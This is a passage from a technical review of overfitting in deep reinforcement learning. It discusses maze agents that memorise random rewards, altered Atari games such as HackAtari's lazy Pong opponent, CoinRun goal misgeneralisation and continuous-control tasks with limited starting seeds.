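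### Putting the missing states into training

Training with random spawning can also fill the gaps in a soft lookup table. In BASIC mazes, Zhang and colleagues found that it improved held-out scores a little. Adding sticky actions gave very similar results. In TUNNEL mazes, training with noise also raised held-out scores, but serious overfitting remained.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* cites these experiments as evidence that sticky actions and random starts often fail to reduce overfitting. Results are more encouraging in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, where OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* reports that randomness in the environment during training improved generalisation more than dropout, L2 regularisation, data augmentation or batch normalisation did. Those agents trained on 500 levels, so they had far more variety to learn from than Agent-1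 had in its ten mazes.

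## A maze agent that learned to navigate and memorised random rewards

An agent that trains on enough mazes learns to find its way around new ones, so it no longer gets trapped in a corner as Agent-1 did. But it may still have memorised which objects in its training levels are worth collecting. Zhang and colleagues produced an extreme case of this by making the rewards random.

### Random signs for the rewards

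The idea comes from image classification, where a network can learn randomly assigned labels for its training images. Such labels contain no pattern, so the network must have memorised them. Memorising might have been too hard for a maze agent, because networks in reinforcement learning are usually smaller and the agent sees far more distinct states than levels.

In an ordinary maze, the two good objects are diamonds and the two bad ones are a bomb and a thunderbolt. For the random version, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability p, independently of the other objects. The level's seed fixes the signs, so a bomb worth +1 in one level is worth +1 every time the agent plays that level. They rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum score at 2.1 and discarded any set of signs that made every reward negative. They changed only the training levels, so diamonds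 are still always good and bombs always bad on held-out levels.

At p = 0.5, the signs in one level give practically no information about the signs in another. (Discarding the all-negative case leaves each object positive in 16 of 31 combinations, a negligible bias.) Each object looks the same whether its reward is positive or negative, so an agent can score well in training only by remembering the signs for each level. With 1,000 levels and four valuable objects in each, it would have to remember 4,000 signs.

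The table shows the scores in BASIC mazes at p = 0.5, averaged over the three best runs.

| Training levels | Training score, dense | Training score, convolutional | Held-out score, dense | Held-out score, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With 1,000 levels, both kinds of network scored close to the maximum in training, so they had memorised nearly all the reward signs that mattered. With 10,000, they no longer came close, but 1.2 points is still a lot, because an agent that ignored the level could expect no gain from the four objects. Larger convolutional networks reached 1.6.

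The held-out scores are what one would expect from an agent that can navigate but cannot tell which objects to collect. An agent that navigated a held-out level perfectly, took each of the four objects with probability one half and finished at the key would average 0.1 points, all from the key, because the good and bad objects would cancel out. The agents trained on 1,000 levels scored 0.2 to 0.3 points less than that, whereas standing still would have lost them a full point.

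A network could have a large capacity for memorising and still generalise. The larger convolutional networks fitted the 10,000 random levels better than the ordinary ones, but with unchanged rewards they also scored 2.1 on held-out levels. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the match between network and task. A convolutional network's shared filters suit a game where a diamond has the same value wherever it lies. Random signs break that regularity, because an object's value then depends on the whole level. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) also tested memorisation with random rewards, but in continuous control, in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*.

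### Agent-3 under sticky actions and from a random start

Agent-3 trained on 1,000 levels at p = 0.5, again without added noise. Zhang and colleagues then recorded two of its episodes on one of those levels, where all four rewards happened to have their signs reversed. The bomb and the thunderbolt were worth +1 each and the diamonds −1 each, so an agent that followed the ordinary rule would lose two points.

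In the episode with sticky actions at ς = 0.25, a repeated action soon moved Agent-3 onto a diamond, which cost it a point. It then collected the thunderbolt and the bomb, and had 0.98 points when it went to the key. Zhang and colleagues judged its play optimal apart from the accidental move onto the diamond.

In the other episode, Agent-3 started from a random location and avoided both diamonds. It collected the two good objects in about 31 steps and took about 19 more to reach the key, without penalty. An agent guessing at random which of the four objects to take would get all four right one time in 16.

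Two episodes on one maze are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the averages for BASIC mazes, where agents trained on random rewards also kept high scores under noise. Zhang and colleagues report that Agent-3 does badly on new levels, as an agent trained on random signs must, but they do not give a separate held-out score for it or name its kind of maze.

### Why a new starting cell changes so little

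Agent-3 had to learn a transition rule and a reward function. The transition rule is the same in every level, so whatever the agent learns about movement in one maze helps in all the others. The reward function differs between levels because each level has its own signs.

With many levels, an agent has much less to store if it learns the movement rule than if it memorises moves. A BASIC room has up to 1,296 states, so a table of the best move for every state in 1,000 levels would need about 1.3 million entries. An agent that has learned to walk to any object it can see needs to memorise only the 4,000 reward signs.

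After a random start, the agent can still recognise the level, recall which objects are good there and walk to them from its new position. G(ℓ, x, 0) is therefore high for every starting location x when ℓ is a training level.

A six-cell corridor is enough to show how Agent-1 and Agent-3 differ. An object lies at each end, and the agent can start in any of the four cells between, numbered 1 to 4 from the left. The two objects look alike, and reaching either ends the episode. In level A, which has red walls, the left object is worth +1 and the right one −1. In level B, which has blue walls, the values are swapped. An agent that reaches neither object scores zero.

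During training, both levels start the agent in cell 2. One agent memorises its routes. It learns to go left from cells 2 and 1 in the red corridor, and right from cells 2, 3 and 4 in the blue corridor. Suppose it stands still in any cell where it has never practised. Another agent learns how "left" and "right" work in general and memorises that red means left and blue means right.

The route-follower succeeds in five of the eight combinations of level and starting cell, so its average is 5/8, or about 0.63. The navigator succeeds in all eight. Both agents then play new corridors with walls of other colours, where a coin toss decides which end is good. The route-follower stands still and scores zero. The navigator walks to one end and is equally likely to win or lose a point, so it also averages zero.

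| Test | Memorised routes | Learned movement, memorised rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Usual start in cell 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sticky actions | 1 | 1 |
| All four starting cells | 0.63 | 1 |
| New levels, on average | 0 | 0 |

Sticky actions have no effect on either score because each agent keeps choosing the same direction. Random starts expose the memorised routes but not the memorised rewards. A longer corridor would not change that, since the navigator would also score 1 from each of 1,000 starting cells. A better sample of starting positions only measures more accurately how well an agent copes with position, which the navigator already does.

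### How an agent can tell which level it is in

This explanation works only if the agent can recognise a level from any starting cell. This should be easy in the maze, because a random start changes only the layer of the network's input that shows the agent's location.

Zhang and colleagues did not look inside their networks for signs of recognition, but Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) did this in *DRED* with agents trained on Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels per game, then trained a linear classifier to identify the current level from the features that the network computes just before it splits into a policy and a prediction of future reward. The classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. Across games and training methods, agents whose features contained more information about the level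 tended to have a larger generalisation gap, with a correlation of 0.6.

The correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a network can carry information about the level without overfitting. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) proves that even the best possible features may reveal something about the level, for example when one action is right more often in some levels than in others. The paper illustrates harmful use of level information with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent sees three parts, infers that this must be level 1, and rejects the triangle because the triangle was faulty in level 1. Agent-3 presumably treats diamonds in a similar way.

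Their mathematics separates the two kinds of information. Let Z be the network's features, L the level and Y some quantity that the features help to predict, such as future reward. The mutual information I(Z; Y) measures how much Z reveals about Y, and it splits into

I(Z; Y) = I(Z; Y | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | Y)].

The term before the bracket, which they call level-invariant, is what the features reveal about Y once the level is known. The bracket is the level-specific part. Future reward tends to have a large level-specific part because it depends on everything still ahead in that level. Training a network to predict future reward, as A3C does, can therefore push it towards features that identify the level.

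One remedy is to give the policy and the reward prediction separate networks. In Procgen, the policy's features then contained 20 per cent less information about the level than shared features did, and the reward predictor's features contained 35 per cent more. Separate networks would probably not have helped Agent-3, because the best action in its mazes depends on the signs, so its policy network would have needed to identify the level anyway.

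Recognition is harder when the level isn't visible. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pass through a junction that looks the same in different hidden versions of an environment. On the first visit, a classifier could not tell from any agent's internal state which version the agent was in. After the agents had gone down one arm and come back, the classifier was almost always right for those with a memory and still at chance for the one without. The agents needed to identify the version to act well, so recognising a context is not overfitting in itself. It becomes a problem when an agent uses it to recall facts that no new level will share.

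### Noise during training

Even if testing with noise does not reveal memorised rewards, training with noise might prevent agents from memorising them. Zhang and colleagues trained new agents with random spawning, with sticky actions at ς = 0.25, and with both, over the full range of p.

In BASIC mazes, held-out scores improved slightly, but agents still fitted even random training levels nearly perfectly. In BLOCKS mazes, the combination made it harder for agents to fit a large number of random levels. In TUNNEL mazes, training scores were not significantly different from those without noise.

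The corridor suggests why noise is such a weak remedy. An agent that starts from all four cells in training gets more practice at walking, but the red corridor still has its good object on the left in every episode. Noise in the position or the actions does not make the link between level and reward any less reliable. It can, however, give the network more situations to handle, which may leave less capacity for storing signs. That could explain the result in BLOCKS, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it. At p = 0.5, a lower training score is hardly a success, because the rewards follow no rule that the agent could learn instead.

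*The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) reports that agents trained without noise in the transition rule can do better in a noisy environment than agents trained in it. This result concerns noisy versions of one environment rather than new levels, but it is another reason not to treat noise as a general cure for overfitting.

Methods that act on the level itself address the problem more directly. In the Procgen experiments, *DRED* compared several ways of choosing the next training level. One favoured levels that were hard to identify from the network's features. It cut the classifier's accuracy from 49 to 19 per cent and shrank the generalisation gap the most, but the smaller gap was of little use because the agents learned less overall and so had the worst held-out scores. Garcin and colleagues instead recommend generating additional levels that resemble the original ones. In a navigation task,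 this method achieved 1.2 times the held-out score of the next best method.

### Is memorising a mistake?

It may seem unfair to fault random starts for missing Agent-3's failure, because the failure was unavoidable. At p = 0.5 the reward signs have no pattern, so memorising them is the right solution, and no agent could have known what a diamond would be worth on a new level.

This argument is correct as a defence of the agent. Without knowing the signs, the safest course on a held-out level is to avoid all four objects and take the key, which earns 0.1. Agents trained on 1,000 random levels scored only slightly less. The argument is a weaker defence of the test, because anyone who saw a score near 2.0 from random starts and expected similar scores on new levels would still be wrong by about two points.

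The results at intermediate values of p are a better answer to the objection, because those training levels do contain a pattern. A diamond gives a positive reward in about four out of five levels at p = 0.2, and in about three out of five at p = 0.4. An agent that learned to collect diamonds and avoid bombs would score 2.1 on every held-out level, where the rewards always have their ordinary signs. The table gives the scores of the convolutional networks in BASIC mazes.

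| Probability p of a changed sign | Training, 1,000 levels | Held-out, 1,000 levels | Training, 10,000 levels | Held-out, 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With 1,000 levels, the training score stays at 2.0 from p = 0.2 to p = 0.5, while the held-out score drops from 1.1 to −0.1. A simple rule would have scored about one point more than the agents at p = 0.2 and about 1.8 more at p = 0.4. In principle, an agent could have achieved a near-perfect score on both sets by memorising the exceptions in its training levels and following the majority rule in levels it did not recognise.

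Random starts don't reliably reveal this avoidable failure either. Zhang and colleagues report that even a large training set brings the noisy scores close to the held-out score only if the changed signs are rare enough.

The agent trained on 10,000 levels at p = 0.2 still relied on memory in training, even though its training and held-out scores were nearly equal, at 1.6 and 1.5. A fifth of the diamonds in training are bad, so before rescaling a diamond there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, compared with a full point on a held-out level. An agent that simply followed the majority rule would therefore score higher on held-out levels than in training. This agent did not, and its held-out score is 0.6 points below what the rule would achieve.

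The objection also has a general form that does not depend on random signs. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) prove in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that, on a finite set of levels, the best policy that uses the identity of the level scores at least as well as the best one that ignores it, and may score worse on new levels. They compare this to speed-running, in which a player who knows a level by heart rushes through it, while a new player has to watch for hazards. Maximising the training score therefore favours memory whenever knowing the level helps, even if a good general rule exists.

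Whether memorising is a mistake depends on which score matters. Zhang and colleagues do not think it is always undesirable and compare it to muscle memory, which lets people act quickly without thinking about every detail. Their example of its drawback is a bicycle whose front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebar right. Someone who can ride an ordinary bicycle may need months to relearn, but can at least notice that the old habit is failing. Agent-3 has no comparable way to notice within an episode that its memory is wrong, because it chooses its actions from the current picture of the maze, which does not show that it has just lost a point for collecting a diamond.

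### Testing movement and rewards separately

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) sorts both tests and training methods by the part of the Markov decision process they alter. Under this scheme, Agent-3's weakness lies in the rewards, which neither sticky actions nor random starts alter.

To test whether Agent-3 memorised rewards, it could be put back in the maze that had four reversed reward signs, with the ordinary signs restored. The layout would be familiar and navigation no harder, so if the agent still went for the bomb and the thunderbolt, memorised rewards would be the only plausible reason. The test works best for agents trained at p = 0.2 or 0.4, because they had the chance to learn the ordinary rule and could be expected to follow it.

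Such a test would not show how far the agent's navigation skill can be separated from the rewards it was learned with. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) discusses methods designed for that separation. In these methods, the agent explores without any reward and learns what it can reach and how. Only then does it receive a few samples of a new reward, which it uses to work out what to do. The paper cautions that a good result can be interpreted only if it is clear which rewards were active during learning.

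Agent-3 trained with random rewards throughout, and one network holds both its movement skills and its memory of the rewards' signs. Its episodes show that it can navigate to the objects it has learned to treat as rewarding. A short period of further training with ordinary rewards, which Zhang and colleagues did not try, would show whether it can use the same skill to pursue different objects. If it soon collected diamonds in every maze, it would have kept its navigation and replaced only its knowledge of the rewards. If it had to learn almost from scratch, its navigation and its memory of the rewards would be more entangled than its play suggests.

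## Agents that master a game and fail when the game is changed

Held-out levels exposed the agents that had memorised random rewards, because the reward signs they remembered no longer applied. Held-out levels are less useful when an agent relies on something that is the same in every level, such as how an opponent moves or which side of the screen the prize is on. A tester has to change the game to detect that reliance.

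### Atari's own game modes

Many Atari games have several modes and difficulty settings, which alter details such as how fast objects move or whether they are visible. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) uses these settings as a test. It calls each combination of mode and difficulty a flavour, and counts 414 flavours of 48 games in the ALE. The games' programmers designed the flavours decades ago to entertain people, so no researcher could have tailored them to make an agent look good or bad.

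Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames in the default flavour of four games, then tested it in nine other flavours without further learning. They used sticky actions (ς = 0.25) in both training and testing. The table shows seven of the nine flavours. The last column gives the score from repeating whichever single action works best.

| Game and change | DQN trained in the default flavour | DQN trained in this flavour | Best single action |
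|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, buses and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Hero, play begins at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 754 | 193 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and a wider ship | 140 | 699 | 181 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 518 | 175 |

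DQN scored 31.4 in the default flavour of Freeway despite the sticky actions. Its score halved in a flavour where some cars speed up and slow down, although moving up while avoiding the cars is a good strategy in both. In Space Invaders with moving shields and a wider ship, the network did worse than a player that never changes its action.

The result for Freeway with buses is harder to interpret, because DQN also scored badly when it trained there. Farebrother and colleagues got a much higher score by training a network in the default flavour, with measures against overfitting, and then training it for 50 million more frames in the flavour with buses. That network scored 25.4, so good play was possible, but DQN seldom learned it from scratch.

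Freeway also gave the clearest sign that the agent was overfitting as it trained. Farebrother and colleagues saved the network every 500,000 frames and tested each copy in the other flavours. In the flavours with buses, the score rose at first, then fell as the network adapted more closely to the default traffic.

In Hero, a game about rescuing miners from a series of mazes, the trained agent could reach level 3 and sometimes level 4 from the normal start. It did very badly when play began at level 5, which adds few new rules. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that it had memorised trajectories. It can't have memorised exact action sequences, because it was trained with sticky actions, but learning roughly which action to take at each point in the first few mazes would explain the result.

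Farebrother and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Without further training, these measures raised the score from 0.2 to 5.8 in Freeway with buses and from 15.8 to 20.6 in Freeway with changing speeds. But they lowered the score from 31.4 to 25.9 in default Freeway and from 43.4 to 31.0 in Breakout with hidden bricks. Farebrother and colleagues concluded that regularisation alone was not enough for a policy to transfer to a changed game.

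### Editing a game's memory

Many of these flavours make the game harder, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the agent learned the wrong thing. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by making the games easier. If an agent plays a game well but fails at an easier version, added difficulty can't be the reason.

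The source code of the Atari games is not public, so nobody can simply rewrite their rules. HackAtari, the tool that Blüml and colleagues used, instead changes numbers in the console's memory while the game runs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Freeway, where memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours and setting them all to zero makes every car black. Other cells control the cars' movement.

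Some changes take more work. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. HackAtari overwrites cell 21, because the game would undo a change to cell 50 at the next step. In a version called Lazy Enemy, HackAtari compares the ball's position before and after each step. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, it writes the opponent's old height back into memory, so the opponent stands still until the agent has returned the ball.

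By 2025, HackAtari had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Blüml and colleagues call a variation a simplification if people keep or improve their scores in it. Among those they expected to qualify were:

- Freeway with all the cars stopped
- Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey, without the monkeys and falling coconuts that can kill her
- Frostbite, in which the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, with the blocks lined up and motionless
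- Boxing and Breakout with some objects in a different colour
- Space Invaders with the shields moved one or three pixels to the right

Blüml and colleagues tested DQN, three algorithms derived from it, and PPO and IMPALA, which train a policy alongside a prediction of future reward, as A3C does. They also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. They took most of the agents, already trained, from public collections. They report that all the agents were trained with sticky actions at ς = 0.25, most of them for 200 million frames. The tests used the same stickiness and up to 30 no-ops at the start of each episode.

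The table gives scores before and after the change for PPO, IMPALA and MDQN, which is based on DQN. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

| Game and change | MDQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 20 → −16 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 34 → 0.4 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, motionless ice | 8,349 → 28 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
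| Kangaroo, no danger | 13,588 → 81 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 95 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 284 → 15 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 6,183 → 820 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, motionless flyers | 63,181 → 190,569 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Most of the drops are far too large to be noise, but not every agent failed on every change. IMPALA handled the stopped cars and lost little in Pong, and two of the three agents scored higher with the motionless flyers in Star Gunner. PPO scored 39 and MDQN 40 in another version of Freeway, called "stop all cars edge", so stationary traffic alone was not what caused their failures.

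IMPALA's average score over all the variations stayed above a human expert's, even though it lost more than half its score in ten of the 15 games in Blüml and colleagues' human comparison. They conclude that an agent's architecture matters more than its learning algorithm. That conclusion is uncertain, partly because their main text and appendix describe different networks for PPO.

Agents that receive a description of the objects were almost unaffected by changes of colour, but most of them still scored much lower when the gameplay changed. The best of these were SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, and their average normalised score fell by 20 per cent.

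### A Pong player that watches its opponent

The drop in Pong has an unusually clear explanation. The opponent's program moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height is nearly always a good guide to the ball's. An agent can use that paddle to decide where to place its own. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut because it gives the right action in training without solving the problem they had in mind.

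Importance maps, the usual way to examine which pixels matter most to a network, do not settle the question, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, much as they did for the Pong network that Danesh and colleagues reduced to a fixed sequence. Delfosse and colleagues therefore changed the opponent. PPO trained for 10 million frames on ordinary Pong fell from 16.0 to −12.6 against the lazy opponent. The altered game is still playable, since PPO trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1.

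The fall in performance shows that the agent depended on how the opponent normally moves. It does not prove the exact rule, because an unfamiliar arrangement of paddles and ball might have been enough to make the network fail. A more precise test would set the opponent's paddle to various heights while keeping the ball on the same path, and record whether the agent's paddle moved to the matching height.

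### Why sticky actions and random starts miss the shortcut

Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle can each be at the top, middle or bottom of the screen, which makes nine combinations. If the opponent always keeps level with the ball, only three of them occur. One agent moves to the height of the ball, and another moves to the height of the opponent's paddle. They choose the same action in those three combinations and different actions in the other six.

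With sticky actions, the agent's paddle sometimes arrives late or overshoots, but the opponent still follows the ball, so the game stays within the same three combinations. The opponent also follows the ball while the agent waits in a no-op start and while the human plays in a human start. In each case the two agents still choose identical actions, so G(ℓ, x, ς) is the same for both at every starting state x and every stickiness ς.

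A tester who controls the game's memory could start an episode with the opponent's paddle at the wrong height, but the opponent would immediately move toward the ball and soon restore the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's. HackAtari's lazy version works because it breaks that correlation again each time the ball comes back.

In the real game the opponent lags a little behind the ball, so the two rules differ slightly, but the scores show that this matters little. PPO scored 18 points in ordinary Pong when tested with both sticky actions and random no-op starts. The same network's score fell by 33 points when the noise stayed the same but the opponent changed. Training with sticky actions had not prevented the shortcut, because a delayed paddle gives the agent no reason to stop watching its opponent.

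### How people coped with the same changes

To check that the altered games were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited ordinary players online (the article gives both 128 and 134 as the number). Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the score, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars that chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it had a different maze.

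People and agents start from very different scores, so Blüml and colleagues compared relative changes:

PC = [(M_changed − R_changed) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|,

where M is the player's score and R the score of a random player. A value of −100 per cent means that the player has lost its whole advantage over random play.

This measure can make similar performances look very different. In the smaller 2024 study, people averaged −13.7 in ordinary Pong and −12.2 against the lazy opponent. A random player scored −20.1 in the altered game. If it scores about the same in the ordinary one, the people gained

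(7.9 − 6.4) / 6.4 ≈ 23 per cent,

while PPO lost 79 per cent. Yet their final scores were almost equal, at −12.2 and −12.6. The people had never played well enough to have much to lose.

The people also had more opportunity to learn. The networks could not change during the test, whereas each person had a quarter of an hour to get used to the new version. Each person had also already practised for about half an hour, and no control group kept playing the original game to show how much practice alone would help. Practice probably doesn't explain the largest gains. In the 2024 study, people's scores in Kangaroo rose from 2,344 points to 12,200 without the dangers, but that study had as few as three players per game.

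The human scores show that the altered games still offered plenty of points, but they are weaker support for the title of the 2025 article. Blüml and colleagues define intelligence narrowly, as the ability to adapt to this kind of simplification. All the agents they tested had learned one game from scratch, whereas the people had years of experience with cars, ladders and other video games.

### A runner that ignores the coin

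In Pong the agent had only one game to learn from, but CoinRun shows that agents can still learn a shortcut when they have a huge supply of different levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes CoinRun as a game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and enemies in between. The only reward comes from the coin.

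In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. The CoinRun agent could still cross a level, but its goal was apparently to move right. It might instead have been heading for the wall behind the coin, so the researchers tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

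The part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values when the agent was standing next to the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its average prediction at any stage of a level.

An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway, so a low score is not the best measure of this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could come from better dodging of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's results with the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent did somewhat better, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin.

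### Why new levels from the same generator are not enough

The original CoinRun generator puts the coin at the right-hand end of every level. An agent that seeks the coin and an equally skilled agent that runs to the right therefore collect the same reward on each level. J_held-out is an average over these levels, so it is the same for both agents, and adding more levels only makes the average more precise. The generalisation gap is also the same, because the two agents have equal training scores.

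Sticky actions and random starts have the same limitation. If a repeated action makes the runner miss a jump, the runner recovers and continues to the right. A random start changes only how far it has to go, since every starting place is to the left of the coin.

Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difference between moving the start and moving the goal in an empty grid of 20 × 20 cells. They did not train agents for this. They generated paths by fixed rules, then asked whether each path looked more like the work of a player with a goal or of a mechanism without one. For a path τ, the probability under the first description is

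p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the possible goals R,

where η(R) is the weight given to goal R in advance. The second description averages in the same way over mechanisms that choose an action from what is directly in front of them.

One rule took the shortest path from any starting cell to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that this rule had a goal. Another rule could follow only one route and moved at random until it reached that route, and its probability was 0.07. Random starts reveal the second rule's failure, which resembles Agent-1's in the corner of its maze. They can't reveal the first rule's failure unless the goal moves as well.

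Changing how the training levels are generated can help a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could find them anywhere in the level.

How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the game. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within larger and larger regions, and the agent kept relying on location instead of the cheese itself until the region was quite large.

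A tester also has to guess which feature to vary. In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not rely on location. But the target's colour and shape never varied. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

### Is a changed game a new task?

Someone could object that these experiments test agents on tasks they never trained for. No agent can predict what a developer will change, and failing at a new game is different from overfitting to an old one. The yellow gem experiment makes this objection persuasive, because nothing in training indicated whether the target was "the yellow thing" or "the line", so the agent's choice was as reasonable as the alternative.

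Farebrother and colleagues expect an agent to handle the flavours because people would play them with much the same strategy. This standard comes from outside the training environment and its reward function. People can apply it only because they already know what a car or a shield is for.

Delfosse and colleagues trained new PPO agents on the altered games. In most of the games they tried, including Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and one-armed Boxing, these agents scored far higher than agents trained only on the originals. This answers only part of the objection. The altered games were not too hard to learn, but the results do not show that the original agents should have managed without the extra training, which is the point in dispute.

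It is most reasonable to call a failure overfitting when the agent could have learned another rule that earned at least as much in training and still worked after the change. In Pong, the agent could have tracked the ball, which was always on the screen, and this works against any opponent. In CoinRun, the agent could have gone to the coin without losing any reward in training. Both agents instead learned to depend on an accidental feature of the game, although the reward gave them no reason to prefer the more reliable one.

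Kangaroo is different because the agent's score of zero without monkeys reflects what the game had rewarded. The ordinary game gives points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues say that the agents tend to fight rather than rescue the joey. An agent that learned to punch was maximising the score it was trained on, and removing the monkeys removed those points. Delfosse and colleagues give another reason for caution. In their experiments, PPO trained entirely on Kangaroo without danger also scored zero, and so did PPO trained on Donkey Kong without barrels. The remaining rewards were probably too far from the start for PPO to find in 10 million frames.

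Further training in the changed game can show how much of an agent's skill carries over. In Hero starting at level 5, a network previously trained with regularisation in the default flavour scored 4,105 after another 50 million frames. A network trained from scratch for the same number of frames scored 1,425, and one previously trained without regularisation scored only 497. The regularised network had evidently learned something about Hero that it could reuse, even though it scored only 117 at level 5 before the extra training. In Freeway, earlier training may help for a much simpler reason. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that it gives the network a tendency to move up, so the agent reaches its first rewards sooner.

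## Continuous control with a limited set of starting states

The agents in Pong and CoinRun depended on features that never changed in training. In continuous control, where an agent moves a simulated body or a robot arm, the starting state can be such a feature. The state is a list of real numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, so no agent can practise from every possible starting state.

### Few training seeds and many test seeds

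Simulators for these tasks are deterministic, and the random seed sets the starting state. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained agents on one to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. They measured the generalisation gap between training and test seeds rather than between training and test levels.

In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. In Acrobot, it swings up a hanging two-link pendulum by turning only the joint between the links. In Reacher, it moves a two-link arm to a goal point, and in Thrower, it throws a ball into a box. Each seed puts the goal in a new place. ThrowerMulti has five boxes, and the agent's input identifies the target box. The agents learned the first two tasks with Double DQN and the others with PPO.

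| Task | Agent's input | Result on unseen seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 numbers | No overfitting |
| Cartpole | Screen images | Clear overfitting |
| Acrobot | 6 numbers or screen images | Overfitting until about 10 training seeds |
| Reacher | 11 numbers | Good generalisation |
| Thrower | 23 numbers | Overfitting with fewer than 5 training seeds |
| ThrowerMulti | As in Thrower, plus the target box | Overfitting even with 100 training seeds |

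In Thrower, the average score on unseen seeds was about −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two, −53 after five and −50 after 100 (closer to zero is better). Training on five goals worked nearly as well as training on 100, whereas the maze agents needed around 1,000 levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau suggest that these simulated tasks contain few accidental patterns for an agent to learn. With richer input, in a task where an agent had to uncover a photograph piece by piece and name what it showed, a gap remained even after 10,000 training images.

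### When a new start is a held-out start

The usual versions of these tasks draw a new starting state for every episode. The agent trains on thousands of them, and the test states come from the same distribution. The expected test score therefore equals the training score, so the test cannot reveal overfitting.

Random starts act as a held-out set only if the agent trained on a limited set of starts and the test uses different ones. Suppose an agent has memorised five starts and scores 100 from each of them but 20 from anywhere else. Testing it on the same five would give an average of 100, which hides the overfitting. If half the test starts were old ones, the average would be 60, which looks like moderate skill even though the agent doesn't score 60 from any start.

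### Starts the agent could have reached

A start can be new to the agent and still be a state that it could have entered during training. Weltevrede and colleagues call such a state reachable, unlike the altered boards in Amidar. In this sketch of two levels, the arrows are possible moves:

- Training level: A → B → goal, with a detour A → C → B
- New level: D → E → goal

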